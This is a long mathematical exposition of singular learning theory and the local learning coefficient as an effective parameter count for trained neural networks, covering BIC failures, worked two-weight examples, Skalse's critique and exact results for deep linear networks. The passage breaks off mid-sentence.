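# Estimating the Effective Parameter Count of Trained Neural Networks with Learning Coefficients

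## Why the number of weights is a poor measure of a trained network

The effective parameter count of a trained neural network is the number of independently adjustable quantities it behaves as if it had. This is usually far smaller than the number of weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts to fit the network's outputs to a set of examples. Many changes to the weights leave the network's outputs unchanged, so counting weights overstates how many quantities the data had to determine. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded around 2000, offers a replacement for the weight count. Its central quantity for a single trained network is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how fast the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance for error shrinks. Twice the LLC serves as the effective parameter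 count. Researchers have estimated the LLC for image classifiers and language models, partly in the hope that shifts in the LLC during training will show when a network's internal structure changes.

### What a parameter count was for

Statisticians first counted parameters to find out how much of a good fit is due to chance. In a linear regression with n observations and p linearly independent predictors, the fitted values are the projection of the data onto a p-dimensional space. The fit therefore absorbs noise in p directions and leaves n − p directions for the residuals. The number p is the model's degrees of freedom. *Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Janson, Fithian and Hastie, 2013) explains that the residual sum of squares then understates the squared error on fresh data by 2σ²p on average, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Twenty useless predictors add 40σ² to this average understatement,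 which anyone who knows p can correct.

Even in a linear model, only non-redundant parameters matter. *Dos and don'ts of reduced chi-squared* (2010) gives the example of a linear model with two parameters that cannot fit two arbitrary data points, because its matrix of predictors has rank 1. The model therefore uses only one degree of freedom. In general, a linear model with P parameters fitted to N data points leaves between N − P and N − 1 degrees of freedom, depending on the rank of this matrix.

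The statistician Bradley Efron proposed an "effective" number of degrees of freedom for methods with no obvious parameter count. It is the sum of the covariances between each observation and its fitted value, divided by σ². In linear regression this equals p, but for other methods it can be very misleading. Janson and colleagues give an example with two observations, each with its own mean, where the procedure may fit only one of the means and sets the other to zero. When both true means are 10,000 and the noise has variance 1, the effective degrees of freedom are about 5,630, although the problem has only two parameters. The number is so large because a tiny amount of noise decides which mean is fitted, so each fitted value jumps between zero and roughly 10,000. Efron's number also describes a fitting procedure averaged over possible datasets, so it is poorly suited to examining one network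 that has already finished training.

### Where the (d/2) log n penalty comes from

The other classical use of the parameter count is to choose between models. Maximum likelihood always favours the largest model, so it needs a correction. Hirotugu Akaike had suggested subtracting the number of parameters from the maximised log-likelihood. Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, used Bayesian reasoning to derive a different correction, subtracting (d/2) log n, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of observations. This is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each parameter more heavily than Akaike's correction once there are eight or more observations.

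To see where the term comes from, and why it fails for networks, a few definitions are necessary. Let w stand for all d weights together, and let p(y|x,w) be the probability that the model gives to output y for input x. The training loss is the average, over the n training examples, of minus the log-probability of the correct output:

Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ,w)

The population loss is the same average taken over the true distribution of the data:

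L(w) = −E[log p(y|x,w)]

Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses in deep learning, both fit this form. A Bayesian begins with a prior density φ(w) over the weights and, after the data arrive, holds a posterior density, which favours weights in proportion to how well they explain the data:

p(w|data) = exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) / Zₙ, with Zₙ = ∫ exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

The normalising constant Zₙ is the evidence, the probability that the model as a whole gave to the data. The free energy is minus its logarithm, so a lower free energy means a better-supported model:

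Fₙ = −log Zₙ

Finally, the Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction:

H(w)ᵢⱼ = ∂²L / ∂wᵢ∂wⱼ

Now suppose the loss has a single lowest point ŵ and looks like a quadratic bowl around it. For large n the training loss has nearly the same curvature as the population loss, so the integrand in Zₙ is a Gaussian bump centred on ŵ, with inverse covariance nH. The volume under such a bump is (2π/n)^(d/2) divided by the square root of det H. Taking minus the logarithm gives

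Fₙ ≈ n Lₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H + constant

This is the Laplace approximation, and the BIC keeps its first two terms. The posterior's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in every direction, so each direction multiplies the evidence by a factor of order n^(−1/2). This adds ½ log n to the free energy per direction, or (d/2) log n for d directions. Schwarz's proof uses the same approach, starting with an exactly quadratic exponent. It then shows that his models, which are linear subfamilies of a standard class of distributions, are close enough to that case because the relevant matrix of second derivatives is a covariance matrix and is positive definite.

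A neural network gives no such guarantee. The formal dividing line runs through the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how much the model's predictions change when the weights move slightly:

I(w)ᵢⱼ = E[ (∂ log p(y|x,w)/∂wᵢ) · (∂ log p(y|x,w)/∂wⱼ) ]

where the average runs over inputs and over outputs drawn from the model itself. A model is regular if different weights always give different functions, w ≠ w′ ⇒ p(·|·,w) ≠ p(·|·,w′), and its Fisher information is invertible everywhere, det I(w) ≠ 0. Any other model is singular. The mathematician Daniel Murfet, speaking to Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a podcast interview, boiled the two conditions down to one idea: changing the parameter changes the model.

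The distinction undoes an old argument against large networks, which is that by the BIC one should almost never choose a deep network because d is so large. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, point out that this argument applies the Laplace approximation to a model for which it is invalid. They also tried the approximation on the final layers of small networks. Its prediction errors were at least ten times those of the alternatives, and the version covering the last two layers failed numerically because the Hessian was degenerate. But the version covering only the last layer, which they had expected to be sound, also did badly, so singularity cannot fully explain the results. This weakens the experiment as evidence, but the mathematical objection does not depend on it.

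### Two weights, one slope

The smallest useful example is a network with one input, one hidden unit, one output and no nonlinearity:

y = w₁w₂x + noise

It stores two weights. Every function it can compute is a straight line through the origin, and the only thing the data can determine is the slope w₁w₂. Let the noise have variance 1, let the inputs have mean square 1, and let the true slope be 6. The population loss is then

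L(w) = ½(w₁w₂ − 6)² + constant

The loss is lowest along a curve that includes the pairs (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−12, −½), which all give the same function. At (2, 3), the Hessian and the Fisher information are both the matrix with rows (9, 6) and (6, 4), whose determinant is 9·4 − 6·6 = 0. The loss curves in one direction and is flat in the other, where w₁ grows by a small percentage while w₂ shrinks by the same percentage.

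The Laplace formula is now useless, because ½ log det H is minus infinity. Changing variables still gives the correct answer easily. Any smooth prior on the two weights implies a prior on the slope with an ordinary finite density at 6, and the likelihood is a Gaussian bump in the slope with a width of about 1/√n. The evidence therefore falls as n^(−1/2), and the penalty is ½ log n. The BIC, with d = 2, gives a penalty of log n, so it understates the evidence by a factor that grows like √n, about 32 for a thousand examples. Writing the slope as a product of fifty weights instead of two would raise the BIC penalty to 25 log n, but the true penalty would stay at ½ log n and the network would still represent the same lines.

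The problems so far could be fixed by counting only the parameter directions that affect the model's predictions. *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (Rao, 2026) demonstrates this fix in linear regression with d stored parameters but only r independent directions, where the exact evidence has a closed formula. The correct penalty is (r/2) log n, so the BIC over-penalises by ((d − r)/2) log n. In simulations with d = 6, the BIC's error grew steeply with log n at r = 1 and vanished at r = 6, while the corrected penalty stayed close to the exact evidence throughout.

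That repair works because the redundancy in Rao's regression is the same at every setting of the parameters, which is not true of the slope model. If the true slope is zero, the loss is lowest along the two axes, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0, and every entry of the Hessian is zero where they cross. Moving either weight alone away from the crossing leaves the loss unchanged, but moving both raises it. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) studies a related network, b·aʳ·xʳ with r at least 2, which also has two weights and one adjustable coefficient. When the true coefficient is not zero, the penalty is ½ log n, the usual penalty for one parameter. When it is zero, the penalty drops to (1/2r) log n. For r = 2, that is the penalty for half a parameter, which no count of directions can produce.

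An ordinary statistical model shows the same dependence on the data. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, took a mixture of two bell curves with three unknowns, namely the two means and the share of the data belonging to each curve. They simulated data, computed the evidence, and plotted twice its logarithm, relative to the likelihood under the true distribution, against log n. A regular model with three parameters should give a slope of −3. With data from a real two-part mixture, the slope was −2.98. With data from a single bell curve, it was −1.62, near the theoretical value of −1.5. The slope is shallower in this case because many settings of the three unknowns describe the same curve. The means can coincide, which makes the shares irrelevant, or one share can be zero, which makes its mean irrelevant. The simulations used only 50 to 100 observations,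 so some gap between −1.62 and −1.5 is expected. Drton and Plummer note the awkward result that the correct penalty depends on the distribution one is trying to learn.

### Redundancy in real networks

Practical networks contain many copies of the slope model's redundancy. The most common hidden unit is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's incoming weights and bias are doubled and its outgoing weights are halved, the network computes the same function. Murfet and colleagues prove that this freedom makes the Fisher information of a ReLU network non-invertible at every nontrivial setting of the weights, and the Hessian non-invertible wherever the network matches the truth. Regularity therefore fails at every nontrivial setting.

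Rescaling alone removes very little from the count, though. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) calculate the reduction for two-layer networks whose units square their input. A unit with 200 incoming and 100 outgoing weights stores 300 numbers and contributes 299 directions after accounting for rescaling. Murfet called such symmetries "boring" in his conversation with Filan because they are visible in the architecture before training starts. He was interested instead in the degeneracy that differs from one solution to another.

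Dead and duplicate units are of this second kind. If all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. If two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output. Cullen and colleagues account for this by counting only distinct, non-zero units in their formula, provided the reduced network has no further special structure. Swapping two units also preserves the function, but it only produces a separate copy of the solution and adds no direction in which the weights can move without changing the function.

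Products of weight matrices can make even more weights redundant. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) studies deep linear networks, which only multiply the input by a sequence of matrices. Two 100-by-100 matrices hold 20,000 weights, but their product has only 10,000 entries. The other 10,000 are accounted for by the fact that inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the two factors leaves the product unchanged. If the product also has low rank, meaning it uses only a few independent directions of the input, the weights can vary in more ways without changing it, and how much more depends on what the network has learned. Nonlinear networks contain similar products, and Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, observes that the rank of the Hessian near trained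 weights is generally far below the number of weights.

Deep-learning researchers had reached a similar view by experiment. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) points to three older lines of work. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard networks could fit randomly assigned labels, which follow no rule, although the same architectures generalised well when the labels were real. Work on pruning found that deleting a large share of a trained network's weights often reduces accuracy only slightly. In distillation, a small network learns to imitate a large one and keeps much of its performance. The random-label result bears most directly on counting weights, because a network that has memorised noise can have exactly the same d as one that has learned a rule.

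A replacement for d therefore has to depend on the particular trained weights and the data, not just the architecture. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, asks the related question of which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the training data. A number that differed between those algorithms would at least help to tell them apart. The physicist David MacKay's earlier count of well-determined directions relies on the Hessian, which is zero at the crossing point of the slope model. Furman and Lau consider it far from clear in advance what should replace d. The LLC is the candidate from singular learning theory, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a measure of a network's effective complexity near a minimum of the loss. The remaining questions are whether the LLC is the right number to replace d for a particular trained network, and whether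 anyone can measure it.

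## The local learning coefficient as an effective parameter count

### Measuring the volume of nearly optimal weights

Counting directions fails where sets of best weights cross, as in the slope model with a true slope of zero. The LLC rests on a quantity that makes sense for any shape: the volume of weights whose loss is close to the minimum. Let w* be a local minimum of the population loss L, and let B be a closed ball around w*, small enough that nothing inside it has a lower loss than w*. For a tolerance ε > 0, define

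V(ε) = volume of { w in B : L(w) − L(w*) < ε }

In the definition of Lau and colleagues, there are a unique rational number λ(w*), a positive integer m(w*) and a constant c > 0 such that, as ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ(w*) is the LLC, and m(w*) is its multiplicity. When m = 1, the logarithm disappears, and multiplying the tolerance by a factor a multiplies the volume by a^λ. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so a relatively large set of weights stays nearly optimal. A higher m adds a little volume through the logarithm without changing the exponent.

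In a regular model, the loss around w* is a quadratic bowl that curves upwards in all d directions. If the curvature in direction i is aᵢ, the weights within tolerance fill an ellipsoid whose half-width in that direction is √(2ε/aᵢ). Each of the d widths is proportional to √ε, so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. The curvatures affect only the constant c. Twice the LLC, 2λ, therefore equals the ordinary parameter count. In a singular model, 2λ is the number of parameters a regular model would need for its volume to shrink at the same rate, and it need not be a whole number.

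Picking out the low-loss region within the ball takes log₂(Vol(B)/V(ε)) bits. The exponent λ is approximately the number of bits added when an already small ε is halved. In a regular model each weight adds half a bit, because halving a quadratic error requires specifying the weight √2 times more precisely.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turned this reading into a theorem about sending data. The sender and the receiver share an architecture. The sender first transmits a model to limited precision, then the n data points in a code based on that model. A coarse model makes the data more expensive to send, and a precise one is expensive itself. The best tolerance is of order 1/n, since n data points cannot justify a finer distinction between models. The total message is then longer than one based on the true distribution by

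λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a bounded term

so each doubling of the dataset justifies about λ more bits of precision. The theorem assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly.

Urdshals and colleagues also give a less formal argument about rounding weights to a grid. They estimate that a network needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight to keep the loss within ε. This is ½ log₂(1/ε) for a regular model, and a tenth of that for a network with 2λ equal to a tenth of d. The estimate is a heuristic because the argument only compares the volume of a grid cell with V(ε). A cubic cell can have less volume than a long, thin valley and still not fit inside it, so the estimate doesn't guarantee that a particular rounding method will keep the loss within ε.

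### Three losses with two weights

Three simple losses show how the exponent and the multiplicity arise. All three have two weights and a minimum of zero at the origin.

For the bowl w₁² + w₂², the weights within tolerance form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. The effective parameter count is 2, as it should be for a regular model.

The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes. Inside the square where each weight lies between −1 and 1, the tolerance allows |w₁| < √ε / w₂². When |w₂| is below ε^(1/4) this permits every value of w₁ in the square, and for larger |w₂| the permitted range narrows. Integrating over w₂ gives

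V(ε) = 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2)

For small ε the first term dominates, so λ = 1/4, m = 1 and the effective parameter count is one half. At ε = 0.0001, the low-loss region of w₁²w₂⁴ has an area of 0.76 and fills 19% of the square, while the bowl's low-loss disc has an area of about 0.0003. Apart from a constant factor, w₁²w₂⁴ is the loss of the network b·a²·x² when the true coefficient is zero, and λ matches the coefficient in the ¼ log n penalty found for that network.

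The loss (w₁w₂)² belongs to the slope model with a true slope of zero, again apart from a constant factor. The condition is now |w₁w₂| < √ε, and the area within the same square is

V(ε) = 2√ε log(1/ε) + 4√ε

Here λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The low-loss region is a cross with arms along the axes. The width of each arm is proportional to √ε divided by the distance from the origin, so each doubling of the distance adds the same area. The number of doublings between the centre and the edge of the square grows like log(1/ε), which is where the logarithm comes from.

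Near any other point on the axes there is only one arm, so λ is still 1/2 but m = 1. The crossing point therefore has the same effective parameter count as its neighbours, 1, but somewhat more volume. The logarithm also slows the approach to the limit. At a tolerance of one millionth, halving ε at the crossing reduces the log volume by about 0.44 bits, compared with 0.5 bits in the limit.

### Reducing other losses to products of powers

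These areas were easy to calculate because the losses are so simple. The loss of a network is usually a complicated function of its weights, but a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, called resolution of singularities, makes it look like a product of powers after a suitable change of coordinates. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives the version that singular learning theory needs. Write K(w) = L(w) − L(w*) for the excess loss. If K is analytic, which means that a convergent power series describes it near every point, there is a map w = g(u) from a finite number of coordinate patches such that in each patch

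K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) ··· u_d^(2k_d)

|g′(u)| = b(u) · |u₁^h₁ · u₂^h₂ ··· u_d^h_d|

The k's and h's are non-negative whole numbers, b(u) is always positive, and |g′(u)| is the factor by which the map stretches volume. The map is built from blow-ups, each of which replaces a singular point with the set of directions leading into it. This separates branches that met at the point from different directions. After finitely many blow-ups, the remaining surfaces cross only as coordinate planes do. The map is one-to-one away from the minima, so no volume is lost or counted twice.

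Even the bowl w₁² + w₂² needs one blow-up, because it is a sum rather than a product. The substitution is w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂, where u₂ is the slope of the line from the origin to (w₁, w₂). The loss becomes u₁²(1 + u₂²), and the stretching factor is |u₁|. The factor 1 + u₂² is never zero, so it doesn't affect the exponent, and a further change of coordinates can absorb it. This leaves k₁ = 1 and h₁ = 1. A second patch, with w₁ and w₂ swapped, covers the steep lines.

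The exponent now follows from a one-dimensional calculation. For a single coordinate, u^(2k) < ε means |u| < ε^(1/2k), and integrating the stretching factor |u|^h over that interval gives a constant times ε^((h+1)/2k). With several coordinates, the smallest exponent dominates as ε shrinks:

λ = min (hⱼ + 1) / (2kⱼ)

where the minimum runs over all patches near w* and all coordinates with kⱼ > 0. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that tie for this minimum, and every tie beyond a single coordinate adds a factor of log(1/ε). For the bowl the formula gives (1+1)/2 = 1. The other two losses are already products of powers, so all their h's are zero. The candidates for w₁²w₂⁴ are 1/2 and 1/4, and the smaller one wins. For (w₁w₂)² both candidates are 1/2, hence m = 2.

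Because the h's and k's are whole numbers, λ is always a positive rational number. A loss has many resolutions, but they all give the same λ and m. Watanabe lists two rules that often make it unnecessary to find a resolution. If a loss is a sum of terms that depend on separate groups of weights, its λ is the sum of the terms' λ's. If it is a product of such terms, its λ is the smallest of theirs. The regular case follows from the sum rule, since each term wᵢ² has λ = 1/2.

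Many mathematical papers start from an equivalent definition that uses the zeta function, ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw, where φ is the prior. The largest pole of ζ, the largest z at which it becomes infinite, is −λ. To see why, suppose V(ε) = cε^λ. The integral over the region where K ≤ 1 is then c·λ/(z + λ), which becomes infinite at z = −λ. *Programs as Singularities* uses this definition to extend the LLC to the codes of Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a finite table of rules.

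### From volume to evidence and prediction error

The volume law explains why λ replaces d/2 in the penalty for complexity. Restrict the evidence integral of exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) to the ball B and, for the moment, treat the training loss Lₙ as if it were the population loss. Weights whose excess loss is far above 1/n then contribute almost nothing, because the exponential is tiny there, while weights whose excess loss is below 1/n contribute almost fully. Up to a constant factor, the integral is therefore exp(−nL(w*)) times V(1/n), and V(1/n) ≈ c n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives the local free energy:

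Fₙ(B) = n Lₙ(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m(w*) − 1) log log n + a bounded random term

Lau and colleagues obtain this formula by applying Watanabe's proof for the whole parameter space to the ball. When λ = d/2 and m = 1, its first two terms are the BIC, so 2λ takes the place of d. When λ = 1/2, it reproduces the penalty for the slope model with a true slope of 6. The slopes that Drton and Plummer measured for their mixtures were estimates of −2λ. Under the formula, a region with a slightly higher loss can have the lower free energy if its λ is small enough, and this trade-off between loss and λ gives rise to Bayesian phase transitions.

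Prediction error follows from the free energy in one more step. A Bayesian predictor averages the predictions of all weights in proportion to their posterior probability. On average, its loss on a new example equals the rise in free energy when that example joins the data:

E[Gₙ] = E[Fₙ₊₁] − E[Fₙ]

Adding one example to n raises the penalty λ log n by λ log(n+1) − λ log n ≈ λ/n, so the predictor's loss exceeds the best achievable loss by about λ/n. With 10,000 examples, this excess is about 0.05 for a regular model with 1,000 parameters (λ = 500) and 0.005 for a singular model with λ = 50, regardless of how many weights the singular model has.

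This result concerns the average over the full posterior, and its λ is the global learning coefficient. Training, however, produces a single setting of the weights. The expected loss of a single setting drawn at random from the posterior depends on both λ and the singular fluctuation; Watanabe's 2024 review covers both. In addition, the model with the lowest free energy does not always predict best. A low LLC at the end of training is therefore not enough by itself to predict test accuracy.

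### What the formulas assume

The volume law requires an analytic loss, without which the exponent may not exist in any useful sense. For example, the function exp(−1/w²) is smooth but so flat at zero that its low-loss region shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε. Networks with ReLU units are not analytic in their weights because a ReLU has a corner at zero. Analytic functions can approximate a ReLU closely, but the approximation can change the details that matter.

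Joar Skalse's *My criticism of singular learning theory* (2023) illustrates this with the loss min(|x|, |y|), which, like (w₁w₂)², is zero along both axes. Its low-loss region in the square has an area of 8ε − 4ε², with no logarithmic factor, so the crossing point has no extra volume and a random walk at low loss spends little time near it. An analytic approximation would be flatter at the crossing and make it look more important.

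The free energy formula requires w* to be a local minimum of the population loss, which nobody observes directly, and to be at least as degenerate as any other minimiser in the ball. Otherwise a nearby minimiser with a lower λ would determine the evidence for the ball, and the formula would give the wrong value for w*.

A less intuitive condition, relatively finite variance, justifies replacing the training loss with the population loss. Let r(x, y, w) = log p(y|x,w*) − log p(y|x,w) be the difference in log-probability on one example, whose average is K(w). The condition is that, for some constant c > 0 and all w in the ball,

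E[r] ≥ c · E[r²]

This condition limits the noise in the comparison between w and w*. Watanabe writes n times the empirical excess loss as nK(w) − √(nK(w))·Aₙ(w), where Aₙ has mean zero. The condition keeps the variance of Aₙ below 1/c. In the region that determines the evidence, nK(w) is of order 1, so the noise is also of order 1 and is part of the bounded term.

Relatively finite variance also implies that all the best weights in the ball make the same predictions. If two of them had equal population loss but different predictions, their total training losses would differ by chance by an amount of order √n, which would be much larger than λ log n. The condition holds automatically when the model can match the true distribution exactly, as in experiments where another network generates the labels. Lau and colleagues consider it unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

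These formulas all describe the limit of large n. The post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* objects that, because networks have so many weights, the errors at realistic dataset sizes could be very large. It also points out that the limit captures only exact degeneracy. For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.001w² has λ = 1/2 because the quadratic term dominates close enough to zero. But at tolerances well above one millionth, the loss is practically w⁴, which has λ = 1/4. Since the evidence depends on tolerances of about 1/n, a dataset of a few thousand examples would give the penalty for λ = 1/4. That value may be more useful in practice, but it is not the λ in the definition. Murfet, discussing Skalse's post, called the validity of the limit an empirical question and said that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at fairly small n in a toy model.

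### Changing coordinates leaves the coefficient unchanged

A measure of complexity should not depend on how the network is parameterized. Some Hessian-based measures do, because rescaling a ReLU unit changes the curvature of the loss without changing the network's function. A short proof shows that the LLC is invariant to the choice of parameterization.

Suppose a map ψ sends the weights w near w* to new weights v = ψ(w), that both ψ and its inverse are smooth, and that each v has the same loss as the w it came from. Let Ṽ(ε) be the low-loss volume in the new coordinates. By the change-of-variables formula,

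Ṽ(ε) = ∫ |det Dψ(w)| dw, taken over the weights with L(w) − L(w*) < ε

where |det Dψ| is the local stretching factor. This factor is continuous and never zero, so on a small closed ball it lies between two positive constants c₁ and c₂. Therefore

c₁ V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c₂ V(ε)

Multiplying a volume by a factor that stays between two positive constants does not change the exponents of ε and log(1/ε), so λ and m stay the same.

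For the loss w₁² + w₂², substituting w₁ = 10v₁ raises the second derivative in that direction from 2 to 200 and shrinks the area where the loss is below ε from πε to πε/10, but the exponent of ε is still 1. The volume at a fixed tolerance ε therefore depends on the coordinates. Lau and colleagues stress that only the exponent in the limit ε → 0 is invariant.

By the same argument, a smooth prior that is positive at w* doesn't affect λ, because it multiplies volumes near w* by a factor between two positive constants, just as the map does. A prior that is zero at w* can change λ, and Watanabe gives the example of Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information. This prior is zero at the singularities, and using it in a singular model raises λ to at least d/2.

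The LLC is guaranteed to stay the same under a change of parameters only if the map and its inverse are both smooth. The substitution w = v³ is invertible, but its inverse, the cube root, has infinite slope at zero. The substitution turns the loss w² into v⁶ and lowers the LLC, λ, from 1/2 to 1/6, although the model can still represent exactly the same functions. A function can therefore have different LLCs in two architectures that represent the same set of functions.

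### One solution, all solutions or a whole class

Weights with equal loss can have different LLCs within one model. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). It is approximately w₂⁴ near (1, 0), so λ = 1/4 there, and approximately w₁² near (0, 1), so λ = 1/2. The corresponding network computes the zero function at both points, so the LLC depends on the weights, not just on the function they compute.

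The global learning coefficient is the smallest LLC among the global minima, here 1/4. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) notes that the LLC at any single global minimum is therefore an upper bound on the global coefficient, but finding the exact value requires checking every global minimum. If training stops at a local minimum with a higher loss, the LLC there need not bound the global coefficient.

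Older measures of complexity describe an entire class of functions. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of yes-or-no classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Like d, it is the same for all networks with the same architecture, but it supports guarantees that hold for every data distribution. The LLC depends on both the distribution and the weights. For instance, if one input is always zero in the data, the first-layer weights attached to it can take any value without changing the loss, so they add nothing to λ.

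### Whether a low coefficient means a simple function

Skalse argues that a low λ does not imply a simple function, even though it means few effective parameters, and few parameters suggest a simple function that will generalise well. The value of λ depends on how the architecture maps weights to functions, and one can design a map that gives complicated functions the lower λ. Skalse accepts that the Bayesian posterior eventually favours weights with a low λ, but under such a map it would favour complicated functions. To explain why neural networks generalise, one would have to show that their own map gives simple functions the lower λ, and the general theorems do not cover this.

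His example is a polynomial with fifteen weights:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit the single data point (1, 1). Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest λ because setting the other coefficients to zero leaves many weights free, but the sum rule shows that this is not quite right. If the data cover enough inputs to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ whether or not its true value is zero, just as λ is 1/2 in the slope model for slopes of 0 and 6. Both functions therefore have λ = 5/2. They differ only in multiplicity, which is up to 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, so the preference for x⁴ grows like a power of log n rather than a power of n. With the single data point, every weight setting that fits has λ = 1/2 and m = 1, so neither function is preferred.

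The objection still holds despite this correction, because we can repair the example by replacing each product of k weights with the k-th power of one weight, so that the constant term becomes θ₅⁵. A coefficient whose true value is zero then contributes only 1/(2k) to the learning coefficient, which totals about 1.14 for x⁴ and 1.54 for the constant. The more complicated function therefore has the lower learning coefficient.

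Lau and colleagues responded with an even simpler example of the same kind. Let f₁ be a simple function such as the identity, let f₂ be a complicated one such as a random lookup table, and let a single weight w between 0 and 1 mix them:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

If f₁ (the identity) is the true function, the best weight is w = 1. Near this weight, 1 − w⁸ is approximately 8(1 − w), so the squared error is proportional to (1 − w)² and λ = 1/2. If f₂ (the lookup table) is the true function, the best weight is w = 0, the squared error is proportional to w¹⁶, and λ = 1/16. Halving a small error therefore takes half a bit for the identity and a sixteenth of a bit for the lookup table.

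They use the example to distinguish two kinds of complexity. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, is a property of the task, whereas the LLC is a property of the model, the amount of information needed to steer that particular model towards w*.

Lau and colleagues defend the definition but agree with Skalse that it would be tautological to explain a network's preference for simple functions by its preference for a low LLC. They add that their example feels contrived, because the weights of a real network seem more like source code than tuning constants. They conjecture, without proof, that the LLC may depend much less on the architecture among neural networks than among models in general, and leave this to future work.

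Murfet's replies under the post made a similar concession. In his view, singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. It reduces that second question to why λ is low for such networks and such data. He also agreed that some popular accounts had led readers to expect more. Skalse called his own polynomial pathological and thought that low λ was almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks. They still disagreed about how much reducing the question to one about λ achieves.

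Another commenter on the post argued for the correlation using the example of a network with four hidden units that learns data generated by a network with three. The spare unit can be dead or a duplicate, which leaves some of its weights free to vary and lowers λ. Functions that need fewer units therefore tend to have a lower LLC. Skalse replied that this explains generalisation only if the processes that generate real data resemble small networks.

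The concession affects some uses of the LLC more than others. Using 2λ to count the parameters a given architecture is using on given data requires no link to simplicity in any wider sense, and a change in the LLC during training is a change in that count. The link is needed to call the network's algorithm simpler because its LLC fell, or to rank different architectures by the simplicity of what they have learned.

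Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, tried to relate volumes of weights to program lengths. He proved a bound on the total prediction error of a Bayesian learner over neural networks on N examples. The bound is the sum of three terms: the bits needed to specify the weights whose outputs match a chosen reference network to within ε, Nε for that tolerance, and the reference network's own error. The match must hold on every possible input, not just on average over the training data, so the bound still applies when the data change after training.

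But for the volume to act like program length, a network learner would also have to predict any program's output with a total error of roughly the program's length plus a constant for the architecture. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures, since even a family of polynomials would count as an architecture. He had expected it to hold for transformers that write out intermediate steps, which can simulate a general-purpose computer with limited time and memory, but he did not find a proof.

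## Networks whose learning coefficient is known exactly

Nobody can calculate the LLC of a large network, so researchers estimate it. They can check an estimator only on models whose λ is already known from algebra, and such models are rare. Lau and colleagues describe deep linear networks as the most realistic of these, and most of the other exact values they list are about twenty years old.

### Why exact values are hard to derive

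The formula λ = min (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) applies only after a change of coordinates has turned the loss into a product of powers. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that such a change exists, but finding one is hard. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) point out that the best known bound on the time needed to compute one belongs to a class of functions that widens with each added weight. Even for two weights, that class contains functions that grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

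Pure mathematics offers limited help in finding the learning coefficient λ, because algebraic geometers mostly study the same quantity over the complex numbers. Algorithms for the complex case compute the Bernstein–Sato polynomial, whose largest root gives the complex value. In the real case, −λ is also a root of this polynomial, but it need not be the largest, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no way to tell which root it is. Learning models are also difficult because their singular points are not isolated, as Aoyagi (2025) mentions in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*.

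### Linear networks of any depth

Deep linear networks are easier to analyze because their output depends on the weights only through the product of the weight matrices. Let the layers have widths h₀ (the inputs), h₁, …, h_N (the outputs), and let the true function be multiplication by a matrix T of rank r. If the inputs vary in every direction, the loss is lowest exactly where the N weight matrices multiply to T. Miki Aoyagi published the global learning coefficient for all widths and ranks in 2024, and her 2025 paper extends the result to networks with biases.

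Write eᵢ = hᵢ − r for the excess width of layer i. Choose the ℓ + 1 narrowest layers, with total excess S, so that every chosen layer has eᵢ ≤ S/ℓ and every other layer has eᵢ > S/ℓ. If no layer has zero excess, then

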